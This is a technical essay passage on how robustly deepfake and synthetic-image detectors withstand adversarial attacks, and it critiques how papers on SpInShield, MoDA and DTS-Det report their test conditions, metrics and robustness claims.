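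Gu and colleagues measured the visible effect of the four fixed distortions in several ways. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the average squared difference between pixels, and a higher value means a smaller change. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, and 0 means no difference. They also estimated optical flow, which is how each part of the picture shifts between frames, and compared its direction before and after the distortion, with 1 meaning the same direction. The last column gives the AUC of SLF, the strongest competing method on this suite.

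| Distortion | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Flow similarity | SLF's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band masking | 46.39 | 0.9709 | 0.0122 | 0.9518 | 69.07% |
| Notch | 54.92 | 0.9960 | 0.0013 | 0.9727 | 71.37% |
| Tilt | 56.21 | 0.9992 | 0.0003 | 0.9771 | 66.64% |
| Noise | 53.41 | 0.9989 | 0.0002 | 0.9799 | 63.46% |

Band masking changes the videos most by all four measures, yet the tilt and the noise do more harm to SLF, so more visible damage to a video doesn't always mean more damage to a detector. Gu and colleagues say that the figures suggest limited distortion but don't prove that the changes are imperceptible.

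The measures can also understate or miss changes. PSNR averages over the whole picture, so changing only one of the 64 patches by ten levels gives about 46 decibels, similar to band masking. The flow measure compares only the directions of movement, not speeds, so a change that slowed every movement without redirecting it would still score a perfect 1.

Two attacks that score the same on one distortion measure can also differ on another. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* compares two attacks at a pixel limit of 3/255, where both bring a detector's AUC to about 0.5. SSIM is around 0.96 for both, which suggests equally mild changes, but LPIPS is about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other. The attack with the higher LPIPS also uses LPIPS in its objective, which may explain some of the gap.

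Gu and colleagues give no such measurements for the adaptive masks, and they didn't ask people to watch the videos. The figures for the fixed distortions can't be used instead, because the attacker can change slow movement more than the tilt can and may concentrate the changes in a few patches.

A limit can also exclude changes that nobody would see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. People hardly notice, but for most pictures it is a large change by the usual pixel measures. Delaying a video by one frame (0.04 seconds) wouldn't bother any viewer, but it shifts the phase of every oscillation, by half a cycle for the fastest flicker, so an amplitude mask can't produce it.

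### From an array of numbers to a file

The four fixed distortions and SpInShield's training masks act directly on the input tensor, the numbers that describe the cropped face. The training masks are applied in 32-bit floating point, without rounding to whole brightness levels. Gu and colleagues don't explicitly say where the adaptive masks are applied, but it is very likely also to the input tensor. They write the adaptive attack in nearly the same notation as the training masks, and they don't list it among the tests that alter an encoded video before face extraction. The pixel attack, which they describe more fully, also acts on preprocessed clips.

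To fool a detector in practice, an attacker has to supply a video file. The attacker must put the altered face back into the full frame, round the pixel values, compress the video and save it. A website may then compress it again. The detector decodes the result, converts it to 25 frames per second if necessary, finds the face, crops it and resizes it. SpInShield also rotates and scales each cropped frame separately to line up the facial landmarks. A patch of the aligned face therefore covers slightly different pixels of the original video in every frame, and the attacker would have to reverse the alignment to put the mask back. A website that trims a few frames from the start can also change which 16 frames the detector analyses together.

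Rounding stopped the toy attack described earlier, and it can stop real ones. Carlini and Farid first looked for the smallest change that would make an image detector accept a fake. Changes with a total size of 0.02, measured as the square root of the summed squares on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the share of fakes caught to 50%. Spread over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about a hundredth of a brightness level per value. PNG is a lossless format, but it stores only whole levels, so saving the image as a PNG rounds the changes away and "obliterates the attack". They then allowed only changes of one whole level. These survived PNG and even JPEG compression, and produced the near-zero AUC reported earlier.

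*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) traces this difficulty to attacks on only part of a system. A working image classifier converts whole-number pixels to decimals before they reach the network, so an attacker who starts after the conversion can find inputs that no image file could produce. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that rounding makes almost no difference to heavily distorted images but can undo attacks that stop just past the detector's decision boundary. An attacker can often repair the damage. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes a search that changes one pixel at a time after rounding. The search restored every attack the paper tried it on, and the paper counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

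For SpInShield, the fixed tilt may be more fragile than the adaptive mask. The tilt's PSNR corresponds to a typical change of about 0.4 brightness levels, and rounding causes a typical error of 0.29. Saving the video, even without compression, could therefore remove much of the tilt's effect. An adaptive mask would also lose its effect on faint flicker. If the original pixels are whole numbers, a uniform cut of −0.5 vanishes after rounding wherever a pixel stays within 1.2 levels of its clip average. But the same cut would change pixels on a strongly moving lip by many levels, which would easily survive rounding.

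### Compression and how attackers allow for it

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) altered the cropped face in each video frame, put it back into the frame and saved the resulting video. The attack computed gradients through the resizing step, so the perturbation suited the original frame as well as the detector's resized input. Against XceptionNet and the smaller MesoNet, which both judge each frame separately, it succeeded on an average of 99.05% of frames in uncompressed videos. Saving each frame with JPEG compression reduced success to 58.46% on XceptionNet and 92.72% on MesoNet.

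To fix this, they averaged the gradient over 12 random transformations at every step. These were blurs, added noise, small shifts and resizing, but not compression itself. The table shows the results for XceptionNet. The second column gives the largest change to any pixel, averaged over the frames.

| Attack | Largest pixel change | Success, uncompressed | Success, compressed frames |
|---|---|---|---|
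| Ordinary | 1 level | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| Ordinary, stronger | 2 levels | 99.85% | 74.69% |
| Averaged over transformations | 2 levels | 99.91% | 84.96% |
| Averaged, stronger | 3.3 levels | 99.91% | 98.23% |

Much of the recovery comes from larger perturbations, though averaging also helps. Doubling the size of the ordinary attack added 16 points, averaging at the same size added 10, and a further increase in size added 13. An attacker with a tight limit on perturbation size couldn't achieve the full recovery.

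Hussain and colleagues also attacked a detector that analyses seven frames at a time, which makes it the closest of the three to SpInShield. The ordinary attack succeeded on every sequence in uncompressed videos and on 77.67% after compression. With averaging, it succeeded on every compressed sequence, but the pixel changes averaged about 15 levels, close to the limit of 16. Attacks on the frame-by-frame detectors needed far smaller changes, although the videos came from a different collection.

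These tests on the sequence detector compressed each frame separately. Ordinary video formats such as H.264 also compress across time, by storing many frames as differences from their neighbours and discarding small differences. Compression across time is a bigger threat to a temporal mask, which works by changing how neighbouring frames differ. Hussain and colleagues tested H.264 in their attacks on the frame-by-frame detectors. At a very high compression level, the averaged attack still succeeded on 80.39% of frames for XceptionNet and 90.50% for MesoNet.

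More recent image detectors show a similar pattern. Mavali and colleagues shrank images to 75% of their size and applied JPEG compression at quality 50 to imitate ordinary social media processing. A harsher version combined blur, resizing to half size, JPEG compression at quality 20 and noise. The table shows average AUCs for four detectors. For each detector, the attacker optimised the perturbations against the other three. In the last row, the attacker also resized the image at random during the search.

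| Images | No processing | Ordinary | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.5% | 80.1% | 66.6% |
| Attack on several detectors | 0.1% | 16.4% | 50.0% |
| Same, with random resizing | 0.0% | 1.5% | 28.2% |

Processing weakened the attacks but never fully restored the detectors' performance. It also made the detectors worse at classifying unattacked images, so a defender gains little by compressing everything heavily. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports the same trade-off, with JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improving detection of attacked images and heavier compression cancelling the benefit.

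Mavali and colleagues also uploaded 200 images, real and fake, to HIVE, a commercial detector whose workings they didn't know. The attack lowered its AUC from 98.9% to 76.6%, and the company confirmed the result. Optimised changes can therefore work against a complete system, although HIVE held up much better than the academic detectors.

The adaptive test of SpInShield may be too harsh, because the attacker's masked videos probably skip the processing involved in saving a real file. Gu and colleagues tested compression and platform uploads only on videos without adaptive masks. If they saved the masked videos as ordinary files and ran the whole detection process on them, SpInShield's AUC would probably rise above 66.01%. The increase would depend on whether the masks work mainly through slow, strong movement or faint flicker, and on whether the attacker had accounted for the file processing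 when searching for masks.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

The budget can make the same test too lenient. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would have to make changes that nobody could detect, and in 2018 they found no compelling example. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

- **an indistinguishable change** to an item that the attacker didn't choose
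- **a content-preserving change**, which people may notice as long as the content remains
- **a non-suspicious input**, which can be anything that looks genuine
- **a content-constrained input**, which can be anything that carries the required content
- **an unconstrained input**

One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to avoid automatic copyright detection. The viewers know that the stream is a copy and put up with odd cropping or a large border, so the attacker can alter the video heavily. Spammers have even more freedom, since they can make an image from scratch.

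A forger spreading a political deepfake needs a video that looks genuine and shows a particular person saying a particular thing. The audience has no original to compare it with. The forger could therefore choose a different take, camera angle or generator, none of which is a small change to an existing video. An amplitude mask limited to ±0.5 covers only a narrow part of these options.

Carlini and Farid agree that a real attacker isn't limited to small perturbations. In their example, someone making a fake social media profile could use any of many invented faces. If a detector catches 90% of fakes, the attacker would need to try ten pictures on average to get one past it, without using gradients or knowing anything about the detector. Carlini and Farid add that ordinary resizing, cropping or recompression often reduces the share of fakes that detectors catch by more than ten percentage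 points.

Gilmer and colleagues also question whether an attacker would use a perturbation at all. Researchers often justify their work with the example of subtle stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but knocking the sign over is easier and needs no machine learning. A detector that resisted every small mask might still fail against an equally simple approach, such as using a generator absent from its training data.

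Carlini and Farid still think small changes are worth studying, because an attack that succeeds under tight restrictions should be easier for attackers with fewer restrictions. But an attack's failure under tight restrictions doesn't show that less restricted attackers would also fail. SpInShield's fall to 66.01% suggests that it is vulnerable to less restricted attackers too, as long as the masks survive in a file. Its lead over DFD-FCG under the same limit is much weaker evidence about which detector would do better against those attackers.

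The argument also changes how much visible damage should count against an attack. Mavali and colleagues criticise RAID, the fixed set of adversarial images described earlier, because its large pixel limits leave visible noise. This objection is fair if the attacker must avoid suspicion, but many viewers would not find extra grain unusual in a grainy picture that has been shared many times. The noise may affect detection more than it affects viewers. On one collection of high-resolution images, HIVE caught 72% of the attacked fakes at a limit of 4/255 and 82% at 8/255, and Mavali and colleagues suggest that HIVE detected the stronger noise itself as synthetic.

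## What a fair robustness claim states

In 2026, two groups of detector developers described their tests as "adaptive". In one group's test, the attacker had the detector's weights, while the other group used altered images from a public collection that predated its detector. Readers can tell such claims apart only if developers report the test conditions with each one.

### Seven parts

| Part | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
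|---|---|---|
| Detector | Version, preprocessing, threshold | Results for a cut-down version pass for results of the full one |
| Data | Sources and numbers of fakes and genuine items | Harder data looks like a stronger attack |
| Attacker's goal | Passing a fake, discrediting a genuine item, or both | Errors that help nobody count as successes |
| Knowledge | Which facts about the detector the attacker has | A test on a hidden detector passes for a white-box test |
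| Permitted changes | Type and size | A mild attack passes for a severe one |
| Search effort | Loss, steps, restarts, queries | A poor search passes for robustness |
| Metric | What the number counts | A ranking score passes for the share of fakes caught |

A fair claim about SpInShield's 66.01% states the attacker's knowledge and search effort, because readers couldn't otherwise reconcile that figure with the 88.94% that SpInShield averaged under random distortions. It also states that the 66.01% is an AUC, so that readers don't conclude that SpInShield catches 66% of attacked fakes.

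A fair robustness claim states the attacker's goal, which is easy to overlook when a detector has only two possible answers. The detector by Frank and colleagues has more, because it also identifies the generator that made an image. Making it identify the wrong generator causes an error but doesn't help a forger, so Carlini and Farid counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real. Even by this stricter standard, flipping the lowest bit of half the pixels cut the share of fakes the detector caught from 99% to 0%.

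### The argument for a white-box attacker

The usual argument for testing a detector against someone who knows everything about it has three premises:

1. Secrecy fails, so a defender can't count on the attacker not knowing the detector.
2. Attacks transfer, so an attacker can work on a substitute even while the secret holds.
3. Attackers move after defenders, so they can design an attack for the detector that is actually in use.

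If all three hold, the fair test is an adaptive attack with full access.

Carlini and Farid hold that a defence is interesting only if it withstands an adversary who knows it is there. This justifies assuming that the attacker knows what kind of detector is in use, which is all that their own black-box attacker knows, but not that the attacker also knows its weights. Cryptographers accept the same principle and still keep the key secret, and a company could argue that its weights are the key. The analogy is weak, though, because a leaked key is worthless once it has been replaced, while a retrained detector may keep the weaknesses of the old one.

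One objection is that attackers rarely get white-box access to commercial detectors, whose models are hidden. In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) test DTS-Det, an image detector that looks for relations between local and overall texture. They assume that the attacker doesn't know which detector a platform uses and can't see its weights, gradients, training data or outputs. This fairly describes many services today, and the hidden detector HIVE held up better than academic ones. But a leak or a departing employee can suddenly give attackers access, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

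The objection about transfer is that it is uneven, as the tests with unrelated backbones showed, and that platforms can limit queries. Query limits stop an attacker who needs 50,000 answers per image, but not a transferred attack, which needs none. Carlini and Farid accept that the owner of an important detector can withhold its details, but reply that their attack without such access also worked.

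Whether the forger or the defender moves last depends on the timescale. A platform that releases a detector moves first, and the forger then needs only one attack that works. But when a fact-checking organisation runs a new detector over old news photographs, the defender moves last. Carlini and Farid think the forger has the advantage over hours or days and the defender over months or years. They add that the half-life of a tweet is minutes, so a correct verdict a year later may come too late to matter.

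The argument also depends on attackers using gradients, and many won't. Carlini and Farid describe a 17-year-old who invented a congressional candidate, Andrew Walz, took his portrait from a website of generated faces and got the candidate's account verified on Twitter. A detector rated the portrait 87% likely to be fake, so it could have stopped him, although it rated the portrait 99% likely to be real after an imperceptible change. In the threat model for their full-body video detector MoDA, Liu and colleagues likewise assume a forger with little expertise who uses ready-made generation services. Against such people, a detector that fails every white-box test may still be worth having. But one expert can do the computing for everyone else. Carlini and Farid optimised a single patch that anybody could paste onto any fake.

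None of the premises holds for every use of a detector, so the assumption should follow the use:

| Use | Attacker to assume |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the detector | White-box and adaptive |
| A platform screens uploads with a hidden model | Knows the public backbones, can transfer attacks, and has as many tries as the platform allows |
| An archive checks old material with a new detector | Used attacks that existed before the detector did |
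| A newsroom sorts ordinary reposted videos | Nobody; compression and resizing are the main problem |

A detector that withstands every change a white-box attacker is permitted to make also withstands an attacker who has the same limits but knows less. A detector that fails a white-box test may still do well against the less informed attacker, but only a separate test can show whether it does.

### Which videos the attacker alters

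The eight scores from the start are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35 for the fakes, and 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for the genuine videos. Suppose the detector flags any video that scores 0.5 or above, and an attacker can move any score by 0.22.

| Altered videos | AUC | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25% | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Fakes only | 62.5% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
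| Genuine only | 62.5% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 37.5% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The attack is equally strong in the last three rows, but altering both classes instead of one lowers the AUC from above chance to below it. The middle two rows have the same AUC but opposite harms, since the detector misses an extra fake in one and flags an extra genuine video as fake in the other.

A forger wants fakes to pass as real and has no reason to alter genuine videos. Someone trying to discredit a genuine recording wants the detector to flag it as fake. An AUC computed with both classes altered combines these two attacks, so it is a severe test of the detector's ranking but a poor description of either threat. RAID alters both classes, so its AUCs aren't comparable with those from tests that alter only fakes.

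### What happens at the threshold

AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Two detectors can both have an AUC of 80% even if one scores 60% of fakes above every genuine video and ranks the rest at random, while the other scores every fake above 80% of genuine videos but below the remaining 20%. If the operator allows 1% of genuine videos to be flagged, the first detector catches about 60% of fakes and the second catches none. A true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate shows this difference. The tester should set the threshold on unaltered genuine videos, as an operator would, and keep it fixed during the attack.

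The false positive rate has to be low because genuine uploads far outnumber fakes. On generators outside its training data, MoDA flagged 4.1% of genuine clips and missed 8.6% of fakes. If one upload in a thousand were fake, then among 100,000 uploads it would flag about 91 fakes and 4,100 genuine clips, so about 2% of the flagged clips would be fake. Liu and colleagues warn about this and recommend MoDA for screening or ranking, not for automatic removal. Carlini and Farid fixed their false positive rate at 5% and called even that high, given how rare synthetic images are.

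The true positive rate also determines how many tries a forger needs. If a detector catches a share p of fakes and each try is independent, the first success comes after 1/(1 − p) tries on average. That gives the ten tries mentioned earlier for a detector that catches 90%, and a hundred for one that catches 99%. Individual results vary widely, and at 90% just over half of forgers succeed within seven tries. If a platform locks an account after five flagged uploads, 41% of forgers still get a fake through before the lock. Real tries aren't independent. Ten portraits from one generator may share the same detectable trace, while a forger who notices what passes can improve the odds on later tries.

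### Comparing detectors

Gu and colleagues attacked every detector with the same optimisation budget. That is better than giving each detector a different budget, but the same settings can still produce a stronger attack on one detector than on another. A step size that works well on one network may work badly on another, which is why Tramèr and colleagues insist on tuning each attack to its target.

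Even the same limit can give an attacker more freedom against one detector than another. Gu and colleagues used each rival detector's own preprocessing. SpInShield reads 16 frames, which gives eight adjustable frequencies, while PTFD originally used 32, which would give sixteen. If Gu and colleagues kept that clip length, the attacker could adjust twice as many gains per patch against PTFD under the same ±0.5 limit.

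Gu and colleagues also ran all the rival detectors themselves. This is normal, and it means every detector faces the same videos. But the designer of a defence knows its weak points better than those of its rivals, and has nothing to gain in the comparison from exposing weaknesses in their own defence. The bias could also favour a rival, since a weak attack makes the rival look more robust than it is. Gu and colleagues mark SpInShield's lead as statistically significant, but a significance test accounts for chance variation and can't correct for a weak attack.

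Tramèr and colleagues followed a better practice. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they broke and offered them code or adversarial examples to check. All but one team replied, and every team that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. When a paper attacks a rival detector, the detector's designers could check the attack in the same way and suggest a stronger one.

### Proofs

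The proof for handwritten digits mentioned earlier covers only a network designed for it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a tight guarantee, or certificate, that works with a neural network of any size or design. The defender runs the network on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes the majority verdict. With two classes, the verdict can't change as long as the total alteration, the square root of the summed squares, stays below

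$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority verdict, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In practice the defender estimates p from the noisy runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

For pixel values from 0 to 1, if σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, then R is 0.58. Spread over one of SpInShield's clips, that is about a tenth of a brightness level per value, while the mildest distortion in the fixed suite typically changes values by 0.4 of a level. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 levels, which could easily hide the faint traces that detectors rely on.

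Adding the noise to the log-amplitudes instead looks more promising. Apart from clipping, applying two masks in turn is the same as applying their sum, so the same theorem covers Δ directly. With eight gains for the whole face, the largest mask within ±0.5 has a total size of 0.5 × √8 = 1.41. If σ were 0.6, the detector would need to give the same verdict on 99.1% of randomly masked copies, which is demanding but conceivable. With 512 gains, the total size rises to 11.3, and no realistic level of agreement would be enough. Neither certificate would cover a change of phase, a new generator or a recompressed file.

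In 2020, Carlini and Farid suggested studying randomised smoothing for detectors of synthetic images. It is unclear whether anyone has since certified the robustness of a deepfake detector. MoDA, DTS-Det and SpInShield have only empirical tests.

### MoDA: 57.12% under a white-box attack

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that MoDA stays "relatively stable" under adaptive attacks. An attack with full access to the model, aimed at its frequency features, reduced its accuracy to 57.12%, compared with 43.66% for RECCE, the best of the three rivals listed. MoDA's accuracy without an attack averages about 95% on familiar generators, so it lost nearly 40 points.

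The attack was run on 200 random clips, but the paper doesn't state how many were genuine. If half were, 57.12% accuracy is slightly better than chance. If the clips came from the whole collection, in which 96% are fake, answering "fake" every time would have scored about 96%. The 57.12% also can't be a share of the 200 clips, because that would be 114.24 clips, so it is probably a share of frames.

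The three-step PGD attack described earlier, also white-box, brought MoDA's accuracy down to 39.4%, lower than the frequency attack did, even though it was too short to use its full perturbation limit. A ten-step attack built on a substitute model, trained on separate data from the same collection, brought accuracy down to 55.41%. An attacker without the weights therefore did about as much damage as the frequency attack did with them, which suggests that the frequency attack was weak. A fair summary would lead with the 39.4% and describe it as an upper limit on MoDA's accuracy under white-box attack. Retraining on adversarial examples raised that figure to 52.3%. Liu and colleagues report the gain as 18.2%, but the two accuracies differ by 12.9 points.

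### DTS-Det: white-box attacks out of scope

Wang and colleagues define their attacker clearly and say that white-box and fully adaptive attacks are beyond the scope of their work. That is a legitimate choice for a hidden detector. But elsewhere in the paper they call their tests "adaptive", even though the adversarial images came from RAID and so were not designed to attack DTS-Det.

DTS-Det's accuracy on these images was 88.1% at a limit of 8/255, 78.4% at 16/255 and 81.6% at 32/255. The abstract gives the 88.1% figure and the introduction gives the 81.6% figure. But a larger limit can't make an attacker weaker, so the fair figure for 32/255 is at most 78.4%. Wang and colleagues also call these accuracies "detection rates". On equal numbers of fakes and genuine images, an accuracy of 78.4% could mean the detector caught anywhere from 57% to 100% of the fakes, depending on its false alarm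 rate.

Another test shows why a robustness claim should state which data it rests on. Wang and colleagues had a generative model redraw fakes to overwrite their traces, and report that the accuracy of F3Net, a competing frequency-based detector, fell from 78.9% to 50.2%. The first figure is an average over 13 generators, but the redrawn images all came from one, Bagel. F3Net was only 55.0% accurate on untouched Bagel images, so redrawing lowered its accuracy by about 5 points, not 29. DTS-Det's accuracy on Bagel images fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, which is still impressive.

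### The reconstruction study: only fakes altered

*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports a successful attack, which needs less support than a claim of robustness. The attacker changes only the fakes, which the paper justifies as the practically relevant setting. With 300 fakes and 100 photographs, the AUC of three detectors generally fell to 50% or below once pixels could change by 3/255 or 4/255. Since the photographs were untouched, the AUC fell because fakes passed as real.

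The paper reports no true positive rates, because these detectors have no built-in threshold and their scores shift between collections. A hundred photographs would also be too few to set a strict threshold, since a single false alarm among them is a false positive rate of 1%.

Its ranking of the detectors is less well supported than its main finding. It names RDD as the most robust, but all three detectors received the same altered images, and nobody tuned an attack to RDD. Most of the tests also left out one of RDD's two components, which measures how well a diffusion model can restore the image's compressed code. In a smaller test, that component got better at spotting fakes as the perturbation grew. The full RDD may therefore be more robust than the main results suggest, or an attacker who included the missing component in the loss might defeat it as well.

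### SpInShield's claim in full

SpInShield's video-level AUC averaged 66.01% on six datasets outside its training data, mainly of face swaps and reenactments, against a white-box attacker who also knew how Gu and colleagues had trained the detector. The attacker searched for a separate amplitude mask for each video, using ten restarts and penalties on large or jagged masks. The attacker changed no log-amplitude by more than 0.5 and very likely worked on cropped frames, not saved files. The same team attacked nine rival detectors with the same settings, and the best averaged 59.45%. Both figures are upper limits on robustness to such masks.

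The claim still lacks the search details noted earlier, such as the number of steps, and does not specify whether the attacker also altered genuine videos. It also lacks a true positive rate. If the scores of fakes and genuine videos followed bell curves of equal width, and the attacker altered only fakes, a threshold that flags 5% of genuine videos would catch about 68% of fakes before the attack and 14% after it. For DFD-FCG, the best rival, the figure after the attack would be about 10%.
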